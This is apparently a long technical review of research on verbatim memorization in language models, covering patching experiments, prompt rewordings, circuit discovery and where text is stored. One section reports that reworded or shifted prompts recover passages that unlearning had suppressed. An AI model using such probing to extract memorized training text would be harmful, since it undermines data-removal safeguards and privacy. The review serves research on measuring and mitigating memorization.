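Replacing the state at "Dursley" at layer 9 doesn't change what the lower layers have already read from it. The replacement still destroys the prediction, so heads in higher layers must be reading from that position. By then, the state there can include information from the surrounding words, which the researchers take as a sign that the trigger is abstract. However, the residual stream also carries the word's identity up through the layers, and a later head could be reading only that, so the depth alone doesn't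 show what kind of information the model uses.

### How abstract is the trigger?

An abstract trigger is a state that many different wordings can produce. If the network represents "Dursley" partly as a character from Harry Potter, another name from the books might produce a similar state and set off the same continuation. Huang, Yang and Potts tested this with Pythia 6.9B, using prompts that went up to "they were". The table shows some of their results.

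| Change to the opening sentence | Does "perfectly normal, thank you very much" follow? |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr" for "Mr and Mrs" | Yes |
| House number ten for number four | Yes |
| Oak Street for Privet Drive | Yes |
| Slytherin for Dursley, and number twenty-one for number four | Yes |
| Weasley for Dursley, "residing at four" for "of number four", and no "that" | Yes |
| Weasley for Dursley | No |
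| Kingsley for Dursley | No |
| "glad" for "proud" | No |

The successful prompts show that recitation doesn't require one exact string. But differences in meaning don't easily explain the failures. The model recited the sentence for the Weasleys when the prompt also changed the address and dropped a word, but not when the name was the only change. It failed to recite the sentence when "glad" replaced "proud", but succeeded with another prompt that used "delighted to assert".

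The researchers acknowledge that a similar meaning is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to set off the continuation. They report that related words do so more often than random ones, but give no rates. All ten successful rewordings they print also keep either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive", so each one gave the model a distinctive name as a cue.

Text before the prefix can also change the model's state. In one case from Satvaty and colleagues, the chat version of Falcon 7B was given the start of a forum post about a computer game to continue. Adding a passage about a different game made the correct 32-token continuation about four million times as probable, perhaps because of the shared topic. But the post repeats itself, and the prefix already contained those 32 tokens, so the added passage may have made the model more likely to copy them from the prefix rather than recall them.

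#### Wording matters more than meaning in training

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested the role of meaning more systematically in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, a study of near-duplicates. They continued the training of four small models on artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then measured how easily one could tell, from the probabilities a model gave to the original passage, that it had been in the training data. By comparing this with the effect of exact copies, they calculated how much each altered copy strengthened the memory relative to an exact one. A value of 0.5 means that two altered copies strengthen the memory as much as one exact copy.

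In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a copy with 10 tokens replaced had a value of 0.65 when the new words fit the context and 0.54 when they were random, so preserving the sense added only 0.11. Replacing five more tokens with fitting words had a slightly larger effect, lowering the value from 0.65 to 0.52. Full paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change much of the wording, had values of only 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more phrases with the original. A copy with 15 random replacements had a higher value than any of the paraphrases, 0.43, even though the replacements badly distorted its meaning.

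These results don't directly contradict those from the Harry Potter prompts, which test what triggers an existing memory rather than how training on one text strengthens the memory of another. Still, if models stored passages mainly by meaning, training on a good paraphrase should strengthen the memory of a passage more than training on a copy with 15 random words in it. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

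Their work also suggests a simpler reason why different wordings can trigger the same recitation. A model that trains on many variants of a passage learns to continue many variants of its prefix, and may need no abstract representation to do so. They examined passages that occur about 1,000 times word for word in SlimPajama, a large training set from which near-identical documents had already been removed. On average, each passage had about 4,000 more copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits.

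Pythia 6.9B may have learned the Harry Potter sentence in this way, since people often quote and adapt it. The paired models would allow a cleaner test, because they were trained on only one wording of each inserted passage. If reworded prompts also triggered recitation in these models, variants in the training text could not be the reason.

### Changing the prompt after unlearning

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer produces a given passage. Researchers usually test these methods with the same prompt they used for the unlearning, so they may not notice if other prompts still trigger the passage.

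Huang, Yang and Potts tested three methods on 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the passage less probable. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr and colleagues had used, changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

For each passage, the researchers then tried about 1,000 altered prompts. Some either continued up to 20 tokens further into the passage or started later. Others replaced one word with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the memorized text, counting only the best result for each passage.

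| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model recited 22% of passages in full when given the original prompt, but 56% when given altered ones. Neuron pruning was more robust, but often made the model repeat itself. A model that no longer recites a passage in response to one prompt may therefore still recite it in response to another.

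The result is weaker evidence for an abstract trigger. The original prompt was tried once, while about 1,000 altered prompts were tried and only the best one counted. If each altered prompt had a one in a thousand chance of restoring a passage, 1,000 independent attempts per passage would restore about 63% of passages. A fair comparison would need an equal number of random changes.

Some of the successful changes also did not preserve meaning. One passage is a notice about unpublished court opinions that begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED". Replacing the first three words with "stay" made the sentence nonsensical, but the model still recited the rest. Another passage is a string of hexadecimal code, which the model recited again after a few characters had changed. In these cases, the unlearning seems to have suppressed the response to one exact prompt, and almost any change may have been enough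 to get around it.

### Why shuffled passages are harder to memorize

If a model looked up passages by a unique identifier, such as an unusual combination of words, it should memorize scrambled text easily, because almost every phrase in it is unique. Huang, Yang and Potts tested this by randomly reordering the tokens of their 100 passages, which keeps the vocabulary but removes the structure.

The models memorized shorter stretches of the shuffled passages than of the originals, except for the 2.8B model when training with the inserted passages began from an early checkpoint, at 10,000 steps. Inserting the passages more often narrowed the gap, especially in the 160M model. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 texts, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce about 12 tokens of an original passage at its peak, and about 5 of a shuffled one. With smaller batches it memorized more of the originals, but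 no more of the shuffled passages.

The researchers conclude that recall involves more than a unique identifier. They are probably right, but their result doesn't rule out an identifier as part of the process. The model has to store a passage's content as well as find it, and shuffled text takes far more bits to store because grammar no longer helps to predict it. Suppose training leaves room for 150 bits about a passage. If ordinary text takes 3 bits per token, the model can store 50 tokens, but if shuffled text takes 10 bits per token, it can store only 15, so the recitation would be shorter even if the lookup worked perfectly.

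One of the study's findings fits this explanation. During training, perplexity fell faster on memorized shuffled passages than on the originals, so the models were learning a good deal about the shuffled passages.

### A single vector that produces a whole text

The same trade-off appears in experiments where a single vector does control a long output. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and placed one trainable vector in front of a chosen text, in place of a token's embedding. They then adjusted the vector until the model reproduced the text.

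With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied nearly the same amount of information in both cases, about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 for the random words. The shorter output for random words is therefore what one would expect from a single store of limited size.

These vectors contain the text itself, not a pointer to a copy in the weights. The Pythia models' training corpus included the books, but a vector could hold about as much text from them as from fan fiction published after the models were trained.

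Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of the tokens to be correct, and supplied the correct preceding text at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test is too lenient. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output, vectors with an average accuracy of 99.96% reproduced only about 40% of the text, because one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Tarasov and colleagues instead added each token to the text only once the model reproduced everything before it exactly. Their vectors still produced an average of 1,438 tokens without error in Llama 3.1 8B, and 430 in Pythia 1.4B.

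A transformer can therefore produce several pages from one vector, so the network's design doesn't explain why Huang, Yang and Potts found no such state in ordinary prefixes. But finding these vectors took a separate search for each text, and they disrupt the model's other abilities. Putting one in front of the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short texts from 62% to 41%, even though the prompt still contained the original words.

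Tarasov and colleagues also blocked attention to the vector at one layer at a time, while supplying the correct preceding text. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the number of correct tokens, so the model was still using the vector even when it had the correct preceding text. In natural recitation, however, the dependence on individual prefix states fades, which supports the view that none of those states plays the same role as the vector.

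The results with these vectors also point to a weakness in the reasoning behind the patching test. Huang, Yang and Potts argue that if the prefix state contained the whole passage, every later token should depend on it. For the books, however, the vector added only about 1,090 correct tokens in texts of up to 1,568, because Llama could predict several hundred without it. Those tokens would seem independent of the vector even though it encodes the entire text. The finding that "much" of the passage doesn't depend on the prefix is therefore poor evidence against a single store. Tokens that don't depend on the prefix and that the control model can't predict would be much better evidence.

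### What replacing one state at a time can miss

The study's strongest claim is that no state in the prefix encodes the whole passage. This rests partly on a failure to find such a state, and the test could miss redundant triggers. Suppose the states for "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" are each enough to identify the sentence. Replacing only one would change nothing because the other would remain, so both would seem irrelevant. The reworded prompts suggest that such redundancy exists, since the model could still recite the sentence after some changes to either name.

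Results from the larger models of Xu and colleagues suggest the same thing. Those models recited book excerpts much less well without the opening words, which should have mattered little if later tokens depended only on their neighbors. The opening may matter as a whole even if the model can do without any one of its states. This is only a possible explanation, because the models and training also differed. Replacing all the prefix states at once would test this explanation directly.

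Attention heads could also move information about the passage from one position to another. At "thank", for example, they can copy information from the prefix into the residual stream, where it is available to later positions. The influence of the prefix states would then fade even though the model still had the information. The finding that "much" depends on "thank" and "very" doesn't show whether this happens, because the random replacements removed both the words and anything else stored at those positions. One could test this by replacing the states at those positions with states for the same words from an unrelated text. If the model then failed to continue the passage, the original states must have contained more than the words themselves.

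Random text is also a crude replacement because it adds information as well as removing it. A state from a football report, for example, gives the later layers evidence that the text is about football. A prediction may change because of this added information, which would make it seem to depend on the prefix more than it does. Replacements from a closely matched prompt would reduce this problem. The sentence about the Kingsleys would be a good choice, since it differs from the original by one name and does not trigger the recitation.

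The evidence is also limited because most of the detailed results come from a small model, with 160 million weights. The check on the larger Pythia 6.9B had no control model to show which tokens were predictable without memorization.

Huang, Yang and Potts also moved single states from the treatment model into the control model, which then produced one or two memorized tokens but almost never four. This is evidence against a single state containing the passage itself, as the trained vectors do. It is weaker evidence against a state that only points to a copy in the weights, because the control model's weights contain no such copy.

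## Does starting a recitation use different parts of the network from continuing it?

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections in GPT-Neo 125M that start a recitation and those that continue it. They report that the connections that start a recitation can also continue it, but those that continue it cannot start it. Their figures differ between these two tests, but the difference may have little to do with recall, because the experiments measure one token at a time and the one about starting a recitation takes half of its prompts from passages the model has not memorized.

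### Where the model leaves the memorized text

The researchers split each of about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts from the Pile into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and kept the 4,047 that the model recited perfectly. They then shortened each prefix from the end until the output no longer resembled the true continuation, which they defined as a BLEU score below 0.3. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the place where the model stops reproducing the memorized text a divergence point.

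One of the passages is the entry on Franz Beckert, who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. The training text continues with a "References" heading and the category "1907 births". Given the shortened prefix, the model instead wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin, and this continuation scored 0.02.

Most of the printed examples are short biographies of athletes. These entries follow a template, and their category names repeat details such as the year of birth, which the prefix often contains. The model may therefore have guessed or copied some of the text counted here as memorized.

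### Two sets of contrasting prompts

Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that lead to different outputs, and Lasy and colleagues built two sets of them.

The decision set concerns the token at the divergence point. For each shortened prefix, the researchers chose the most similar non-memorized prompt after which the model writes the token found in the training text. For example, one shortened prefix introduces Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer. The training text ends the sentence there with a full stop, but the model writes "who". The researchers paired this prefix with a non-memorized prompt about the South Korean sprinter Seong Nak-gun, after which the model does write a full stop.

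The continuation set, which the paper calls branch comparison, concerns the token after that. Both prompts contain the same shortened prefix and differ only in the last token. When the prompt ends with "Marek is a Polish weightlifter.", the model continues with "He", as in the training text. When it ends with "Marek is a Polish weightlifter who", the model continues with "competed".

In each pair, one prompt has the label "clean" and the other "corrupted", but the memorized token is on opposite sides in the two sets:

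| Set | "Clean" prompt produces | "Corrupted" prompt produces | Corrupted states in the clean run | Clean states in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | the model's usual token | the memorized token | should start recall | should prevent recall |
| Continuation | the memorized token | a different token | should block recall | should bring recall back |

The paper mixes up the directions once. It describes putting clean states into the corrupted run of the decision set as a way to induce memorization, but in its own summary of the tasks, this removes memorization. The direction also matters because the two directions often give different results. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, inserting corrupted states (noising) shows which parts are necessary for a behavior, and inserting clean ones (denoising) shows which parts are sufficient.

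### How the method scores 32,491 connections

In this kind of analysis, a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Each component receives the sum of what all earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so researchers can treat every earlier component as directly connected to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in the smallest GPT-2, and the percentages that Lasy and colleagues report imply the same number for GPT-Neo 125M.

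Patching a connection changes only what one component receives from another:

$$\mathrm{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the other prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection stays intact and 0 if the researcher patches it.

Testing every connection this way would take tens of thousands of runs, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the two outputs, $z'_u - z_u$, by the gradient of the loss at the receiving component. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but like any method that relies on a plain gradient, it can miss important connections where the loss is locally flat.

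Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $h_v$ is the input to component $v$, $L$ is the loss, and $m$ is the number of blends, which both studies set to 5.

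Suppose a connection carries the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the five gradients, ordered from the most corrupted blend to the clean prompt, are −2, −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0. Plain attribution uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, so its score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. The integrated version uses the average gradient, −1.4, so its score is (0 − 1) × (−1.4) = 1.4. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection carried the corrupted value.

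Lasy and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of connections with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Faithfulness places the result with the circuit, $c$, on a scale between the whole model's results on the corrupted prompts, $b'$, and on the clean ones, $b$:

$$F = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

When they insert corrupted states into the clean run, they reverse the scale, so a score of 1 always means that the output moved all the way to its target.

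Hanna and colleagues compute $c$ by corrupting everything outside the circuit, which tests whether the circuit can perform the task alone. Lasy and colleagues' figures fit a different procedure, patching the circuit's connections while the rest of the network runs normally. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that information from the prompt can then still travel through connections outside the circuit. A high score under this procedure shows that a few connections can change the output, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

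### A small circuit for starting, a tiny one for continuing

The size of each circuit depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

| Effect of patching | Measure | Connections | Share of model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start recall | memorized token's logit minus usual token's | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Start recall | memorized token's logit alone | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
| Prevent the start | usual token's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
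| Block continuation | how often the memorized token comes first | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Block continuation | memorized token's logit | 78 | 0.24% | 0.96 |
| Bring continuation back | how often the diverging token comes first | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
| Bring continuation back | memorized token's logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |

A compact circuit for starting recall therefore exists in only one direction, and only when measured by the gap between the logits of the memorized token and the usual token. This gap can close because the memorized token's logit rises or because the usual token's logit falls. Raising the memorized token's logit took at least 1,923 connections, and the researchers considered circuits that large too noisy to examine further.

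They next tested each circuit on the other set of prompts. The 141-connection decision circuit worked very well on continuation. When they patched it to block recall, the share of prompts on which the memorized token ranked first fell from 97.35% to 12.93%, about the same as when they replaced every connection (13.26%). When they patched it to restore recall, the share rose from 13.26% to 68.87%, and a decision circuit with 332 connections raised it to 88.00%.

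The continuation circuits did worse on the decision prompts. To start recall, patching has to move the average logit gap from −1.36 to 4.32. The 14-connection circuit moved it to 0.98 (a faithfulness score of 0.41), the 78-connection circuit to 2.02 (0.59) and the 141-connection circuit to 2.77 (0.73). The decision circuit also has 141 connections, but it is a different circuit. In the opposite direction, the 14-connection circuit lowered a logit that it should have raised. The paper lists its faithfulness as 0.38, but the formula gives −0.38.

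In all three cases, the memorized token ended up with a higher average logit than the usual one. With the 14-connection circuit, this was only because the usual token's logit fell further, from 13.02 to 7.70, while the memorized token's fell from 11.66 to 8.68. The usual token's log-probability dropped from −5.55 to −21.82, so the model would almost always have written a token other than these two. Even the largest continuation circuit barely raised the memorized token's logit, to 11.78. On this evidence, Lasy and colleagues are right that these circuits don't start a recitation.

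### What the two tests measure

It is less clear that the decision circuit starts a recitation. The full stop after "South Korean sprinter" is not recalled text, because the researchers deliberately took that prompt from a passage the model has not memorized. States from this prompt that make the model put a full stop after "South Korean fencer" may only carry the information that the sentence should end there. The 141 connections could be a circuit for choosing between a full stop and "who" in short biographies. Comparing two versions of one memorized passage, one that triggers recitation and one that doesn't, would be a better test of recall.

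A simpler problem with the continuation prompts is that they differ only in their last token, so any set of connections that carries that token's identity to the rest of the network should pass the test. In one pair, the prompt describes a Pakistani man and ends in either "field" or "politician". After "field", the model predicts "hockey", which requires little memory of the passage. This could explain why 14 connections are enough and why the decision circuit passes the continuation test so easily.

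Circuit size may also contribute to the asymmetry. Hanna and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two tasks unrelated to recitation. Their circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) scored 0.61 at matching capitals to countries, but the capitals circuit scored 0.20 at naming categories. They attribute this to the category circuit being much larger. The decision circuit is ten times as large as the smallest continuation circuit. Between the two circuits with 141 connections, the scores are closer, at 1.00 and 0.73, but they rest on different measures. The first measure counts how often a token ranks first, so it can reach its target as soon as another token overtakes that one. The second requires the logits to move the full distance.

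Neither test lets the model keep writing to see whether a recitation follows, but the results show how much the next prediction depends on the last token. The model predicted the next token correctly 97% of the time after the memorized token and 13% of the time after the diverging token. This fits the evidence that models rebuild passages token by token, since a single written token can return the model to the memorized passage without any separate "recitation mode" inside the network.

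### Code, email and web text

The researchers had found the circuits on Wikipedia text. They repeated the continuation test on three other parts of the Pile and recorded how often the memorized token came first:

| | Code (GitHub) | Email (Enron) | Web text (Common Crawl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, after the memorized token | 77.57% | 86.41% | 90.54% |
| Unpatched, after the diverging token | 9.87% | 19.55% | 5.24% |
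| Blocking with the decision circuit | 9.25% | 3.28% | 5.24% |
| Blocking with the 14-connection circuit | 10.17% | 20.47% | 4.46% |
| Inducing with the decision circuit | 50.04% | 51.53% | 47.38% |
| Inducing with the 14-connection circuit | 31.49% | 22.84% | 23.81% |

Both circuits blocked recall about as well as replacing the whole network's states did, but neither fully restored it. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms for preventing memorization are general, while those for inducing it depend on the type of text. They suggest that blocking may work by promoting alternative tokens.

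A more ordinary explanation is that almost any disturbance will block recall, because only one token is correct. The figures for the alternative token support this. On web text, after blocking with the 14-connection circuit, the memorized token ranked first in 4.46% of cases and the expected alternative in 17.98%. Some other token ranked first in more than three-quarters of cases, which suggests that patching disrupted the model's predictions instead of redirecting them.

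The evidence that inducing recall depends on the type of text is also weaker than it looks. The decision circuit closed 59% of the gap between the two unpatched rows for code, 48% for email and 49% for web text. It closed only 66% on Wikipedia, the original domain, so most of the shortfall was present before any change of domain. The paper's faithfulness scores don't show this because they count how often the diverging token disappears, whether or not the memorized token replaces it.

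### Zero and mean ablation

If a circuit carries out a specific function, disabling it should impair that function, whichever method a researcher uses. Lasy and colleagues therefore replaced the circuits' states with zeros, or with averages over many prompts, instead of states from the matching prompt.

The decision circuit lost much of its effect when zeros or averages were used in place of states from the matching prompt. Those states had moved the logit gap to 4.1, close to the target of 4.32, while zeros moved it to 1.04 and averages to between 2.22 and 2.36. In the other direction, patching should have raised the usual token's logit from 9.4 to 13.02. Instead, even states from the matching prompt lowered it to 7.6, and averages lowered it to about −1.

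When the 14 connections in the continuation circuit were removed, the memorized token came first in at most 0.05% of cases. This is far below the 13.26% that remained when the researchers replaced every state in the network with its corrupted counterpart, so the 14 connections probably carry something the model needs for nearly all text. A likely candidate is the connection from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, which Hanna and colleagues found essential in their tests. Lasy and colleagues used random sets of connections as a control, and these scored close to zero, but a random set of 14 out of 32,491 would almost never include that connection.

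The researchers attribute the failures to unnatural internal states, since replacing states with zeros or averages can push a network outside its normal range. This explanation is reasonable, and the pattern also appears outside memorization. *CircuitKIT* (2026) applied the same discovery method to Llama 3.2 1B on sentences in which the model has to name the right person. The circuit scored 1.00 with states from a matched prompt, but only 0.35 with the rest of the network zeroed. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. The seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed all used different procedures.

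Two other papers give reasons to doubt very small circuits found this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared integrated gradients with ACDC, a slower method that patches connections directly. In the four larger models in the study, circuits from integrated gradients retained 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size retained 79 to 99%. The selection can also be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that changing two of the method's settings produced a circuit that shared almost nothing with the typical one (an overlap of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1).

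Lasy and colleagues were skeptical of the 14-connection circuit and suggested that it may be a critical but incomplete part of the mechanism. They recommended repeating the work with direct patching and larger models, but no one appears to have published such a study for verbatim recall. The closest later study, by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, switched off whole attention heads and did not trace connections between components.

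### A fragile trigger and a spread-out store?

Lasy and colleagues found it easier to stop a recitation than to start one. They see a conflict with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorized passages are harder to corrupt than other text. To reconcile the two results, they propose that memorization combines a small trigger circuit, which is easy to disrupt, with a store of text that is spread throughout the network and hard to change. The trigger, which they believe they found, determines whether the model uses the memorized text. If they are right, safeguards would work better if they targeted the trigger.

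The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized passages with non-memorized ones, while Lasy and colleagues compared blocking recall with inducing it. Recitation of a passage can survive most single-word changes and still be easier to stop than to start. Lasy and colleagues also deliberately made their prompts fragile by cutting every prefix back to the point where recitation fails.

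Other work gives some support to the idea of a fragile trigger. Xu and colleagues' tests with shifted prefixes, and tests with altered prompts after unlearning, both suggest that a model can fail to access a passage that is still in its weights. But the evidence for distributed triggers suggests that access may depend on several cues at once, and these results can be explained without a dedicated circuit.

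The evidence that memorized text is stored across the network is weaker. Lasy and colleagues inferred this from the difficulty Stoehr and colleagues had in editing memorized passages, and didn't look for it themselves. Yet unlearning in the Stoehr study worked best when it changed only a small fraction of the weights, which would be surprising if the text were spread evenly through the network.

A recitation may also have many weak points instead of one trigger at the start. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared each model with a reference model that had seen less of the text in question, and calculated the difference at every token:

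$$\omega_t = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If a memorized sentence gives someone's phone number, both models can predict the word "is" before the number, so $\omega_t$ is near zero there. It is high for the digits because only the first model has learned them. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30 to 89% of the total advantage. In a Qwen3 model tested on school mathematics problems, positions with an advantage came in runs of only 1.64 tokens on average. So the model seems to draw on memory at scattered points, between words it could have predicted without it.

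A failure at any of these points can end an exact recitation, so recitation would be easy to block even without a trigger circuit. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, exploited such weak points in OLMo 7B. For each of 634 passages, their method searched the continuation for the tokens where a small weight change would most suppress the text. After at most five such changes per passage, the researchers could recover only 24.45% of the continuations from their original prefixes, even with 21 attempts at each.

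## Do attention heads or feed-forward layers hold the text?

A circuit shows how information moves through a network, but not which weights store the memorized text. Most of the evidence suggests that the feed-forward layers are the main store and that attention heads gather the information needed to find a passage there. Nguyen and colleagues tested this division most directly, but they used random bits and one-layer models, and the test restored accuracy only to above chance. In Pythia models trained on real text, attention weights also seem to store some of the memorized information.

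### The older view: feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the idea of a feed-forward store its usual form. They described the layer with the same sum over neurons that Haviv and colleagues later used in their idiom experiments:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

In their interpretation, each $k_i$ is a key that the layer compares with the input $x$, and $v_i$ is the value stored under that key. The layer returns a mixture of the values for all keys that match $x$ to some degree, unlike a dictionary, which returns one entry.

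Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 training prefixes that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these prefixes and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to prefixes ending in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

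The values fit the idea of a simple lookup table less well. In such a table, each value should favor the token that followed the prefix its key matched best. The researchers multiplied each value by the output matrix to see which token it favored. In layers 1 to 10, this was almost never the expected token. In the upper layers, the two matched for at most 3.5% of values, which is still far above chance (0.0004%).

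A typical prefix activated 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. A single neuron is therefore unlikely to hold a memorized continuation, although Geva and colleagues suggest that one may hold a very common pattern. They studied ordinary text, not recitation, and did not test the neurons by changing them. Researchers still use the key-value formula, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

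In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) searched for the feed-forward neurons that mattered most to each memorized passage and switched them off. With their best search method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. The same neurons also helped the model recite other memorized passages, so none of the methods could cleanly erase just one. The study searched only the feed-forward layers, so it can't show whether attention weights matter as much.

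### Moving states between two nearly identical models

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* examined both attention heads and feed-forward layers, using two 160M models: a treatment model trained on the inserted passages and a control model that was not. Both models read the same prefix. The researchers then copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model and checked whether the control model wrote the memorized text.

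The experiment used about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages, excluding the quarter that the control model predicted without help. An initial check copied the output of the memorizing model's last layer into the control model, which then produced the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models represent information in largely compatible ways. Copying states from single layers could produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. After the first token, the control model has to continue with weights that were not trained on the passage.

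The main aim was to find out whether a layer contributes to recall through weights that changed when the model learned the passage, or only processes a changed input in its usual way. For each feed-forward layer, Huang, Yang and Potts ran the control model in three conditions:

- **None:** it receives the treatment model's residual stream and attention output at that layer, but its feed-forward layer still works from the control model's own input.
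- **In:** its feed-forward layer also receives the treatment model's input, but processes it with the control model's weights.
- **Out:** it receives the treatment model's feed-forward output directly.

The reuse ratio compares the results:

$$R_{i,n} = \frac{p^{\mathrm{in}}_{i,n} - p^{\mathrm{none}}_{i,n}}{p^{\mathrm{out}}_{i,n} - p^{\mathrm{none}}_{i,n}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model writes the first $n$ memorized tokens after the change at layer $i$. Suppose $p$ is 20% in the first condition, 44% in the second and 60% in the third. The ratio is then (44 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 60%. The control model's ordinary weights would account for 60% of the layer's contribution, and the other 40% would require the treatment model's weights. The researchers calculated the ratio for attention layers in the same way, with the roles of attention and feed-forward layers swapped.

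For the next token, most feed-forward and attention layers had ratios above 50%. The exceptions were feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, counted from zero in a 12-layer model, with ratios of around 30%. Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that these four layers probably store memorized information. There are two of each kind, so the result doesn't favor either.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a layer's contribution. If a layer raises the success rate by 50 percentage points and has a ratio of 60%, its changed weights account for 20 points. If another layer raises it by 10 points and has a ratio of 30%, its changed weights account for 7 points. The layer with the higher ratio would then hold more of the memory.

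The text could also be spread across the network even if the ratio is high in most layers. If learning a passage changed every layer slightly, each layer's own change would be small compared with the changes already present in its input, so most ratios would be high even though every layer held part of the text.

### Memorizing with frozen weights

Another experiment in the same study separates the two components more clearly. Huang, Yang and Potts continued training Pythia 160M in three ways, updating only the feed-forward layers, only the attention heads, or all the weights. The feed-forward layers contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads 17%. Most of the rest are in the embeddings and the output matrix.

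When each passage occurred once in 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention heads memorized an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. At once in 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen model could memorize the passages. The researchers conclude that memorization requires changing the feed-forward layers, but that a model can largely reuse the attention it learned from ordinary text if a passage is frequent enough.

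This is good evidence that feed-forward layers can store most of a passage, but it doesn't show that attention stayed the same. The researchers froze the attention weights, not the attention patterns. Queries and keys depend on the residual stream, so changes in a feed-forward layer can alter where heads in later layers attend. The attention-only model also had half as many trainable weights as the feed-forward-only model, which may have contributed to its poor result.

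Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze parts of small transformers at their random starting values, then trained the models to memorize 262,144 random associations. Each association linked a key to one of 512 numbers, so it held 9 bits of information.

| Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
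| Everything trainable | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| Random attention pattern, the same for every input | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable weights, so accuracy was bound to fall. But the amount stored per trainable weight also fell by more than half, which suggests that feed-forward weights are better suited to storage.

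Attention also matters, since freezing the query and key matrices lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, although they made up only 8% of the trainable weights. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and the feed-forward layers work together, with the feed-forward layers contributing more. However, their task involves single associations, while a model reciting a paragraph must also track its position in a long text.

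### Swapping weights in a model trained on random bits

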